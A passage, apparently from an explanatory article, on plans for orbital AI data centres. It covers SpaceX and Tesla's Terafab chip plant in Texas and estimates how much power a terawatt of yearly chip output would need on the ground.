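Cheaper launches or long enough delays in connecting data centres on the ground could change the result. Musk has promised a first launch in late 2027. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most.

Other companies have flown only small tests. Starcloud, an American startup, ran one AI processor in orbit in late 2025. Google's October 2026 test satellite carried four processors and had 1,000 watts of solar power, according to *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan* in Tom's Hardware.

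### Terafab

SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, which Musk also runs, are building a chip plant called Terafab in Grimes County, Texas. According to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?*, construction of the $16.8 billion first phase began in October 2026, and some of the chips are for data centres in space. The whole project could cost $55 billion to $119 billion. Intel, a partner in the project, says the aim is one terawatt (1,000 GW) of computing a year, as quoted in Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026).

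Making that many chips would take little energy compared with running them. If they were like Nvidia's Hopper processors, making them would require about 760,000 wafers a month, the output of seven or eight large plants. Those plants would use a little over 3 GW of primary power, not counting the production of memory chips. Terafab plans to generate its own electricity from gas, which would avoid drawing on the grid but still use gas that others could burn.

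One year's output of chips, running constantly, would draw 18 times as much power as all data centres did in 2025. That is more than a quarter of the world's electricity today, or 12% of its primary energy. SpaceX's launch goal of 100 GW a year would put only a tenth of these chips in orbit. The rest would need power on the ground and would compete for it with homes and factories unless someone built new power stations for them.
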